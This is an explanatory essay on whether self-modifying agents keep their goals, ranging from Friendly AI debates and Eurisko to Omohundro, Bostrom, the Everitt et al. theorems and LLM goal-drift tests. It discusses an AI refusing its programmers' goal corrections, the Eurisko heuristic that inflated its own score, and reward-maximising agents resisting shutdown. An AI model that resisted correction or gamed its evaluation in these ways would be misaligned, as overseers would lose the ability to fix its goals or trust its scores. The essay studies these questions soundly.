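# Agents that reason about their own goals: goal stability, self-reference and uncertainty about values

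## Final goals, uncertain goals and the first debates on friendly AI

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by the results it expects from them. People and chess programs are both agents. Most of the agents that people have built never examine their own goals. A chess program, for example, searches for winning moves but has no way to evaluate whether winning matters. An agent with a good enough model of itself could consider whether to keep its present goal, what the goal means, and whether its makers gave it the right one. If it could also rewrite its own program, which the literature calls self-modification, its conclusions could change everything it did afterwards.

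Philosophers have long asked such questions about people. Around 2000, a small group of programmers and futurists began asking them about artificial intelligence because they expected machines to become far more capable than their makers. If such a machine had a slightly wrong goal, people might not get the chance to correct it.

### Goals, utilities and evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the book-length design study that started much of the debate, begins with a thermostat. It turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, which keeps the room near 73. This behaviour is directed at a goal, but the device contains no representation of a room at 73 degrees. An agent in the fuller sense represents both the world as it is and the world as it should be, and picks the action that it predicts will lead from one to the other.

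A mind chooses an action by predicting its results, so its beliefs matter as much as its goals. If it wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. Someone who sees only the fire cannot tell whether the mind had a bad goal or a false belief.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve something else. A commuter opens the car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do a job, and does the job for money. Such a chain has to end in a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake (older texts say "supergoal" or "terminal goal"). An instrumental goal gets all its value from the goals it serves. In one of Yudkowsky's worked cases, a goal is worth 14.81 and some event has an 83% chance of bringing it about, so the event is worth 12.29 as a means. If the agent learns that the event does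 not help after all, the event loses that value. A final goal cannot lose its value in this way, because its value never depended on a prediction about what it would lead to.

Agents seldom know for certain what their acts will lead to, so a theory of choice needs numbers for value and for likelihood. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

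EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 10 if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

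If the three utilities are changed to 4, 8 and 2, the order of preference stays the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. A programmer who ranked someone's preferences correctly but got the distances between them wrong could still build an agent that does the wrong thing.

Bayes' rule updates the probabilities in these sums as evidence arrives. It multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Yudkowsky applies the rule to a "friendly AI", his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. The AI is 90% confident that some action X is friendly, and it waits to hear from its programmer. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, X is friendly in 90,000, and the programmer says so in 72,000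 of those. X is unfriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmer approves it by mistake in 100 of those. X is therefore friendly in 72,000 of the 72,100 worlds where the AI hears approval, so approval raises its confidence from 90% to 99.86%. Disapproval would lower it just as decisively. Silence raises it to 95.24%, because the programmer is more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one. Approval has such a large effect only because the example assumes that the programmer wrongly approves a bad action just one time in a hundred.

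### Being unsure of the goal itself

An agent with this equipment can be unsure of the facts, as the walker is about the rain, or unsure which act serves its goal. People also speak of an agent being unsure what its goal is or ought to be.

People can mistake uncertainty about means for uncertainty about ends. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight violently over which side of the road people should drive on. Both parties want fewer traffic accidents because they value human life, but they disagree about which side is safer. The inhabitants would call this a moral question, though a traffic-control AI that wanted fewer accidents could settle it by counting crashes.

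Doubt about a final goal has no such remedy. The householder might mean to set the thermostat to 68 but turn it to 73 by mistake. If the device's thermometer reads two degrees high, the device is wrong about a fact, and a second thermometer will expose the error. If crossed wires turn the heating on when the room is hot, the device is taking the wrong action for its goal, and the room soon drifts away from 73. But neither kind of check would expose the wrong setting, because the thermostat measures every error in degrees from 73, and when the room is at 73 it is working perfectly by that measure. The setting is a mistake only in relation to the householder's wish, which is not recorded anywhere in the device.

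Expected utility theory has the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values are appropriate. A walker who begins to doubt that staying dry deserves a utility of 5 cannot settle the doubt by calculating expected utilities, because the 5 is one of the inputs.

People do seem to question whether they want the right things, though, and sometimes they change their minds. One reason may be that no single human motive is clearly the highest. Yudkowsky notes that one could place a person's final goals in their declared philosophy, in their emotions, or in pleasure and pain, and he calls the whole arrangement a "godawful mess". The mess is useful here, because someone who doubts one motive can judge it by the others. An agent with a single, cleanly written utility function has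 no other standard to judge it by unless its designers supply one. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who argued with Yudkowsky's circle, wrote in *SIAI critique* that values can only be derived from values. If that is right, an agent that doubts its goal must hold some other value fixed while it does so, and the designer has to decide which.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat encountered a practical version of the problem at Stanford, well before the term "friendly AI" existed. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts in fields from set theory to chip design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so its rules could examine, alter and delete other rules. Each rule had a "Worth" score of up to 1000.

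Eurisko became known for winning the Traveller wargame tournament, in which players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. In 1981 most players bought about twenty very large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, because he had gone through its output every morning, throwing out rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes rather than naval insights. For example, under the tournament rules a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

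The same kind of search found a loophole in Eurisko's own scoring. H59, one of the first heuristics it produced, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group were excited but could not see why it scored so well. They watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard the group might add. The group eventually set apart a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

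Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first, which solved the problem.

Lenat describes each of these cases in a paragraph, as a strange bug. H59 was a piece of code with no ambitions, and it scored well because the scoring rule had a flaw. It shows that a program with access to its own evaluation can raise its score without doing more of what the score was meant to measure, even if nobody intends this. The rule against machine-made rules failed differently. It didn't tamper with a score, but made a general judgement that happened to apply to itself, and it would have deleted everything else Eurisko had learned about learning if it had not deleted itself first.

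Yudkowsky quotes both stories and calls a self-modifying system's wrecking of its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He grants that sealing off the goal system worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he rejects it as a permanent solution. He argues that a more capable system will eventually understand its goal code's purpose well enough to improve the code and foresee which changes would be disastrous, and a permanent lock would prevent the improvements too. Until the system has that understanding, he thinks it should leave the code alone.

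### The Singularity Institute and its thought experiments

Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Much of the debate took place on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list that had opened in February 2000. Yudkowsky circulated an "open commentary" draft before releasing version 1.0 on 15 June 2001.

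Disagreement about how quickly an AI would become more intelligent lay behind many of the other disputes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, suggested that this was the participants' main difference. According to Yudkowsky, Goertzel had in mind an AI that grows more intelligent slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky expected a very rapid ascent and thought it sensible to overdesign for that case even if it was not certain. A slow ascent would give people time to notice a bad goal while they could still repair it, but for a fast one, whatever makes repair possible would have to be in place beforehand. Yudkowsky therefore asked designers to make several worst-case assumptions at once, including that the AI can alter its own goal system as it likes and that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors.

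No machine in 2001 could do any of this, so nobody could run the experiment. The debate relied instead on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls intuition pumps. Philosophy Now's *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C Dennett* quotes a description of them as "little stories designed to provoke a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition". In *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (Brockman 1996), Dennett says he coined the term as an insult to John Searle's Chinese room, the story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. Dennett said the story was not a proper argument. He came to think that such stories are fine if people use them correctly, and that many of the great ideas of philosophy are intuition pumps.

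Their weakness is that they rely on the listener's intuition, which may be a poor one. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, stress that Dennett gives intuitions no special authority and thinks we must give them up when science gives us good reason to. Stories about AI need particular care, because nearly all our intuitions about minds come from dealing with people. We expect a person who is attacked to retaliate. But as the Alignment Forum summary of Yudkowsky's work points out, a young AI might never think of retaliating, because in animals retaliation depends on evolved machinery that programmers may not have copied.

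### A goal that lasts and a goal that people can correct

In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a programmer tells a new AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The horrified programmer tries to revise the goal, but the AI answers that it has no reason to accept a revision that would make the copies less likely.

The argument behind this joke can be made without it. Suppose that an AI has three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. Its programmers propose to delete G3. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three goals if it refuses, but for only two if it agrees. It judges both futures by its current goals. It refuses because the first future fulfils all three and the second only two, not out of spite or a wish to survive.

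Designers have good reason to want an AI that reasons like this, because a system that improves itself will rewrite its program many times and could lose a good goal along the way. The comparison of three with two already protects the goal against the AI's own edits, much as a peaceable person would refuse a pill that made them want to murder. But it also protects G3 if the programmers chose that goal by mistake. Yudkowsky calls such an AI "too stable", since it will defend itself against its programmers' improvements as well as against internal damage. He wanted a design that would keep its goal through self-improvement and still let people correct a goal they had got wrong. He proposed that the AI treat its stored goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, which he called external reference semantics.

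Lenat never faced this conflict. He deleted Eurisko's rules each morning as he saw fit, and although the program kept models of its users, he describes none that predicted what it would lose from his deletions. An agent that could compare achieving all three of its goals with achieving only two could predict that loss before he made the deletion.

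## The argument that a rational agent keeps its goals

The AI that refuses to give up G3 follows reasoning that later authors usually introduce with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi doesn't want people to kill each other, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. In *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, he knows what the pill does and refuses it. He expects that if he took it, he would want to murder people and would go on to do so, and he regards those deaths as bad.

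The earliest version of the pill seems to come from Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He was answering the worry that an AI with free access to its own code would rewrite its goals. He accepted that the AI could do this, but thought that the ability gave it no motive to. He wrote that he himself would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because "currently I prefer that my fellow humans not die".

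Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill varies slightly between tellings. In Arbital's version, he considers how many people will die. In the forum post *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, erratio has him refuse because he doesn't want his future self to do things that his present self is uncomfortable with. Erratio then asks whether he should take the pill if he were the only person who could stop a researcher from completing a disastrous AI. A Gandhi who wants as few deaths as possible might well take it, while one who objects to killing anyone himself would still refuse. Both decide by considering what the pill would lead to, and neither needs a rule against changing his goals.

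The story is persuasive partly because nearly everyone shares Gandhi's goal. Arbital therefore repeats the argument with a goal that few people would mind seeing lost. Its example is a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. The machine expects that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal.

### The argument in steps

Without the story, the argument looks like this:

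1. The agent chooses the act whose predicted results are best according to its goal.
2. It can predict how a change to its goal would change what it does later, and what would follow from that.
3. It judges those results by the goal it has now, while it is making the choice.
4. A future self with a different goal would achieve less of what the present goal calls for than a future self with the same goal.
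5. So, unless the change brings some other benefit, the agent will refuse it.

The argument doesn't require the agent to value stability. Counting paperclips gives the paperclip machine enough reason to guard its goal. It doesn't need a second goal of never changing its goals, though people sometimes assume that it would. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that has already lost its goal, which would have no reason of this kind to want it back.

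Yudkowsky's comparison of three fulfilled goals with two follows these steps. He contrasts it with the case of an instrumental goal. If the AI pursues S1 only because it expects S1 to lead to G1, it can consider in advance that evidence against this link might turn up. It will approve of the rule "if such evidence arrives, drop S1", because it expects the evidence to arrive only if S1 really is useless. So it has no reason to protect S1 from correction. If it is certain of G1 itself, it can't approve a similar rule for G1, because it doesn't think any evidence could count against G1.

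Counting three goals against two leaves out the time and resources that dropping G3 would free for the other two, which might make up for the loss. Suppose that full achievement of each goal is worth 1, and that with all three goals the AI would achieve 0.8 of each, for a total of 2.4. Without G3 it might achieve 0.95 each of G1 and G2 and nothing of G3, for a total of 1.9, so it should still refuse to drop G3.

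The objection also fails with other numbers. If pursuing G3 set back the other two goals so much that the best total came from ignoring it, the AI could ignore G3 without deleting it. The three-goal AI can follow any plan that the two-goal AI would follow, so it can do at least as well by the three-goal measure. Deleting a goal can only help if storing it has effects apart from the plans it leads the agent to choose.

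### Omohundro and Bostrom

Yudkowsky made his calculation for one kind of AI, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the conclusion holds for almost any sufficiently advanced system. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which he presented at a conference in March 2008, lists several "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect the system's utility function from modification.

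In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues from economics. He imagines someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. A theorem of economics holds that an agent can avoid being exploited in ways like this only if it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Markets and natural selection remove such weaknesses only when a competitor is exploiting them. Omohundro expects that a self-improving AI would look for them in its own program and remove them before anyone exploits them.

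The AI would also want to write its goals down clearly, because its future selves will make further modifications and can only serve its present goals if they know what those goals are. Once it has an explicit utility function, it has to protect that function, since any change would alter everything it does afterwards. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. A random mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, might give it the goal of burning them. The agent would then be working against its original goal, which is worse than failing to achieve it.

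An agent can resist even a harmless addition to its goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists people who want it to play checkers as well. If the robot would otherwise play a hundred games of chess, but would play only sixty once it also cared about checkers, then by its current goal the change loses forty games of chess, and the forty games of checkers that replace them have no value.

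However, the theorem shows only that an unexploitable agent behaves *as if* it were maximising a utility function. The agent need not contain one the way a thermostat contains a setting. Omohundro fills this gap by claiming that self-improving systems will want to make their goals explicit. This is plausible for a system that plans its own redesign, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of goal preservation, which he calls "goal-content integrity", in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to act on them in the future if it still has them. He limits the claim to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns.

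He thinks that for software, the reason to keep its goals may be more basic than the reason to survive. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little need to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

Bostrom also questions the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do so. Similarly, an agent protects its goal because it has worked out that the alternative is worse.

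Both authors allow exceptions, for instance when a utility function takes up a lot of scarce memory, or when others can read the agent's goals and will treat it better if it changes them. In these cases the stored goal has effects apart from the actions it leads the agent to choose.

An agent may also have a reason to keep its goal but be unable to do so. Arbital notes that a less advanced agent might understand that it should preserve its preferences without knowing which changes to its code would preserve them. To stay stable, it would need either considerable skill at modifying itself or enough caution not to try. An agent without that skill could lose its goal while trying to improve its memory, so the argument predicts only that an agent will try to keep its goal, not that it will succeed.

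### Does the goal justify itself?

An agent that uses a goal to justify protecting that same goal seems to be arguing in a circle. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2001, while discussing Eurisko's rule H59 and what a more mature system should do with its goal code. He answered it by distinguishing a goal's content from its representation. The content is what the goal is about, such as there being plenty of hamburgers. The representation is whatever stores the goal in the agent's memory and makes the agent act on it.

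Yudkowsky imagines asking a man why he cares so much about hamburgers. The man replies that if he didn't care about them, he would probably end up with far fewer in his collection, and that would be awful. This is circular because the man is using his love of hamburgers to explain why he should love them. Yudkowsky then considers why he would refuse a prefrontal lobotomy. He can answer that he values his intelligence. He sees nothing circular in this, even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision, because they are physical objects that do something he values.

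An agent can treat the stored copy of its goal the same way, as equipment. If the hamburger lover were a robot, the goal stored in its memory would help produce hamburgers, as a working grill does, so the robot would have the same reason to maintain both.

The distinction also explains why a well-designed agent wouldn't inflate its own instrumental goals, as H59 inflated its score. Suppose that subgoal A has a 90% chance of leading to some further goal and subgoal B has a 95% chance. If the agent changed the stored figure for A to 100%, it would start choosing A over B. A's real chance would still be 90%, so each such choice would lower the agent's chance of reaching the further goal by five percentage points. An agent that foresees this has no reason to make the change. In Yudkowsky's design, subgoals can't promote themselves, because a higher-level process makes every decision and considers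 only how well the final goals will be achieved.

This argument explains well why an agent guards the goals stored in its memory, but not why it should have those goals in the first place. The man in the example went wrong by using it to justify wanting hamburgers. Omohundro's book lover would refuse to become a book burner, and a book burner would refuse to become a book lover for the same reasons, so the argument can't be evidence that either of them has the right goal. If a memory fault swapped their goals overnight, each would spend the next day guarding its new goal as carefully as it had guarded the old one.

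### Three ways of valuing the future

One objection is that a very clever agent, if it could choose its own utility function, would choose one that is easy to satisfy and get a perfect score for ever. The usual reply is that the agent would judge this plan by its present goal and reject it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this reply holds for some agents but not others.

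Everitt and colleagues model an agent that acts in a series of steps. At each step *t* it takes an action, observes what happens, and assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the history so far. A utility that comes *n* steps later is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later utilities count for less. Each action combines an ordinary act in the world, such as moving a chess piece, with a choice of the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can therefore change its goal at any step. They measure how well the agent does by its original utility function, u₁, which they assume captures what the designers wanted.

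They compare three ways in which an agent might calculate the value of an action. All three add up expected future utilities, and they differ in which utility function does the scoring and in how the agent predicts its own later acts:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ u₍ₖ₊₁₎(hₖ), where hₖ is the history up to step *k*.
- An **ignorant** agent scores every step with its current function, Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ), and predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to its own program.
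- A **realistic** agent also uses its current function, Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ), but predicts that after a modification it will act as the modified agent would.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see what each agent would do, suppose every step is a whole game, a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win. If it rewrites its goal, it plays the current game as usual, but after that it has no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones and wins 10%.

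If it keeps its goal, all three methods give 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6. Their results differ if it types the command.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

Rewriting the goal is worth 1.5 by the original measure, whichever agent does it. The hedonistic agent calculates 10 because its new function scores a loss the same as a win. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to the constant function is always optimal for such an agent. They warn that designs based on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward signal, can have this flaw. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and it could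 be hard to stop. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* excludes such reward maximisers from its discussion of advanced AI's goals and considers only agents whose utility function covers states of the world.

The ignorant agent has no wish to rewrite its goal, but it may do so by accident because it can't see that rewriting makes any difference. In the model, self-modification also includes accidental physical damage, such as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Designers who think of an agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build an ignorant one.

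Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal according to u₁, at least in the situations it reaches. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but the changes will be harmless by that standard. Hibbard had proved in 2012 that an agent of this type has *some* optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. The later theorem covers all its optimal policies, which is more useful for safety because a designer can't choose which of several equally good policies the agent will settle on.

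So self-modification is harmless if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its current utility function. These two conditions are the second and third steps of the argument about Gandhi, and the proof confirms that the argument works when both hold. But Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its value function is the expected u₁-utility of what will really happen. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. The theorem can't show whether any actual machine would calculate in this way.

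The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened. Omohundro describes a similar problem with a robot that keeps a count of its victories. If its goal is to maximize the count, it can increase the number without playing. He thinks the solution is to define the goal by what happens in the world.

The word "harmless" is also accurate only if u₁ is right. If the designers made a mistake in u₁ and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, like the AI with three goals. If they meant the agent to improve its utility function as it learned more, it may modify itself to stop learning, because its present function gives it no reason to want a different one later.

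### Pei Wang's objection

All these versions of the argument assume that the agent has a final goal that stays separate from everything it learns. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thought that no intelligent system would have such a goal. He defended this view in April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. Such a system starts with some goals and uses its beliefs to derive others from them. Its beliefs come from experience and are often incomplete, so the derived goals may conflict with one another and need not follow logically from the original ones. The original goals still matter, but Wang thought it wrong to assume they would always dominate the system's decisions. He compared making a safe AI to raising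 a child, in which education matters more than design. Designers could guarantee safety by fixing the system's goals, knowledge and resources, but he thought the result would be an ordinary computer with no intelligence.

Muehlhauser agreed that the system's instrumental goals would change with experience, but replied that an advanced AI would still have reason to preserve its final goals, and quoted Bostrom's statement of goal-content integrity. Wang had also pointed out that fixed goals alone don't determine behaviour, which also depends on knowledge and resources. Muehlhauser granted this but thought we could still predict a good deal. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, we could be fairly confident that it would, even without knowing which moves it would make.

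The next day Wang wrote that they had made their different beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time. He never responded to the passage from Bostrom, which doesn't really answer his objection. Bostrom explains why an agent would protect its final goals if it has them, but Wang doubted that an adaptive system's original goals would remain its final goals.

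Human behaviour gives Wang's doubt some support. Someone may take up accountancy purely for the money, come to love the work, and carry on long after they stop needing the salary. This could not happen in Yudkowsky's design, because the subgoal would lose its value as soon as it stopped serving the final goal. Wang expected intelligent systems to be more like the accountant. Bostrom also notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, though he suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

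Even on Wang's view, the argument can apply to adaptive systems. If at some point one goal dominates such a system's others, and the system can see that its experience is weakening that goal, it has the same reason to intervene as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. A young accountant who wanted only money, and who foresaw that they would come to love the work enough to turn down better-paid jobs, might choose another profession. But most young accountants don't foresee such a change, and a system that always has too little knowledge and too few resources often wouldn't either.

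## Whether giving up a goal is irrational, and what language models do

According to the argument for goal preservation, a rational agent will refuse anything like the murder pill. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) hold that a rational agent may refuse the pill but does not have to.

Southan and colleagues base their case on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. An agent is means-rational if it takes suitable means to its ends, and ends-rational if it chooses those ends for good reasons. For example, someone who believes that murder is wrong has an ends-rational reason to stay peaceful. Bostrom and Omohundro can't use such reasons, because they want their conclusion to cover a superintelligence with almost any final goal, including a pointless one. They have to rely on means-rationality, which Southan and colleagues think is too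 weak to support it.

### The timing problem

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves this goal. If she doesn't press it, she will wake up on the second day without the goal, and she knows that the wall will then stay half painted. She paints all through the first day and leaves the button alone. The argument that she has done nothing irrational goes like this:

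1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has at the time.
2. On the first day Marian has the goal, and she does the painting that it requires.
3. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she doesn't have the goal, so it makes no demands on her.
4. At no time, then, does she neglect a required means to a goal she has.
5. So means-rationality doesn't require her to keep the goal.

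Southan and colleagues grant that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so it would be rational for Marian to press the button. They also don't predict that advanced AI will drop its goals. An AI might keep its goal for moral reasons, because losing it would make its life worse, or because its programmers had locked the code. But rational agents don't all have these reasons just because they have goals.

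Philosophers' work on ordinary plans makes the conclusion sound less odd. Suppose someone intends to catch a six o'clock train, believes that this requires setting an alarm, and doesn't intend to set one. On the "wide-scope" view, only this combination is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out of it: intending the means, giving up the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two. A traveller who decides to skip the train is no longer incoherent.

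Requirements like this one also apply to a single moment. Ferrero (2012) observes in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that the stock examples all concern attitudes held at the same time, and that it isn't obvious whether any rational requirements apply across time. If none do, having had a goal on the first day doesn't rationally oblige Marian to keep it on the second.

### The button as a means

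Critics mostly attack the claim about the first day. When Marian decides to leave the button alone, she still wants the wall painted and knows it won't be unless she presses the button. She is therefore neglecting a necessary means to something she wants at that moment, and pressing the button is as much a means as opening the paint tin. The critics don't need a requirement that applies across time, because she has the goal and the belief on the same day she makes the decision. Brunero gives them some support from another debate in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, where he argues that people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend before they have begun to act on it.

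Southan and colleagues foresaw this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself now of a means one will need later. Marian would be irrational if she threw away her brushes on the first evening while expecting to want the wall blue the next day. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian threw away her brushes, she would fail to achieve a goal she still had, whereas if she gave up the goal, she would never fail at anything that was her goal at the time.

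This exception is hard to defend, because whether an agent chooses its means rationally is separate from whether it succeeds. Suppose that Marian throws her brushes away and a neighbour happens to finish the wall overnight. She gets her blue wall, but she still acted irrationally when she threw out something she expected to need. People can also take every sensible step and fail. Whether an act is rational depends on how it looks at the time, judged by the goal the agent then has. By that test, leaving the button alone is as irrational as throwing away the brushes.

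### What it means to have a goal

Another example shifts the dispute from rationality to the nature of goals. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A critic would say that on Monday she should count one failure if she drops the goal, since she will refuse the slice, and none if she keeps it. Southan and colleagues reply that she doesn't fail at *her* goal either way, because if she drops it on Monday, eating cake is no longer her goal on Tuesday.

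The same two ways of counting apply to a machine. Suppose it can make ten paperclips a day for two days, and on the first day it can choose to want cakes instead from the second day on. If its goal is that as many paperclips as possible exist, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it aims only never to neglect whatever goal it has at the time, both plans score perfectly. Everitt and colleagues' "realistic" agent counts in the first way, so it keeps its goal. Southan and colleagues think that means-rationality alone doesn't require an agent to count that way.

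Critics answer that an agent barely has a goal if it is just as content to give the goal up as to achieve it. It is strange to say that a machine was trying to fill the world with paperclips if it would be just as content to stop wanting them. Southan and colleagues use "goal" in a weaker sense, to mean an end that an agent intends to bring about, because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would care about things in the way people do.

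On the thin definition, their conclusion may well hold for some conceivable agents. But it doesn't apply to the realistic agent, which will keep its goal whether or not anyone calls giving it up irrational. The defenders of goal preservation do lose some generality. They now have to argue that people will probably build agents of this kind, perhaps because useful agents must plan ahead. Southan finds this plausible, but Omohundro and Bostrom wanted an argument that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

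### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the argument differently in *Instrumental Convergence?*, assuming standard decision theory but nothing about what the agent wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose intrinsic desires are drawn at random, and asks which choices are then more likely to be rational for her. He finds a bias towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom predicted. He also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

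A small calculation shows how random desires can produce such a bias. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, and her present desires give each a random value between 0 and 1. If she keeps these desires, she will pick the outcome she now prefers, which is worth 2/3 on average. If a new random set replaces them, she will pick the outcome she now likes less half of the time, and the average falls to 1/2. Judged by her present desires, keeping them is never worse and is better half of the time.

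The bias has exceptions when the change has other effects. Suppose that changing her desires would also give Sia a different pair of outcomes to choose from, and that she knows which one she would then pick. In one draw out of three, that outcome is better by her present desires than either of the original two, so she should change her desires.

Nobody would design an AI by drawing its desires at random, and an agent may have several goals that conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying in existence may help with one goal without helping with the agent's whole set of goals, and that we can't tell whether it does without knowing what all the goals are and how much each one weighs. The same is true of keeping a goal. Omohundro's chess robot resisted learning to want checkers, but it might have welcomed the change if it had cared even more about playing whatever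 its owners enjoyed.

### Goals that researchers assign to language models

Experiments on these questions use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. Developers then train them further to be helpful and follow instructions, but nobody writes a utility function for them. An operator can assign a model a goal in a "system prompt" before the conversation, and the model may also have values it acquired in training.

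In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep an assigned goal. They had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio for 30 quarters. In one version, the system prompt gave the model the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards profit, though none contained an instruction to change its goal. They compared each model's purchases under this pressure with those it made without it. A model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission shares without pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

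All four models drifted from their goals. With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions. Adding a few sentences that described this as the model's "one and only goal" reduced the drift substantially.

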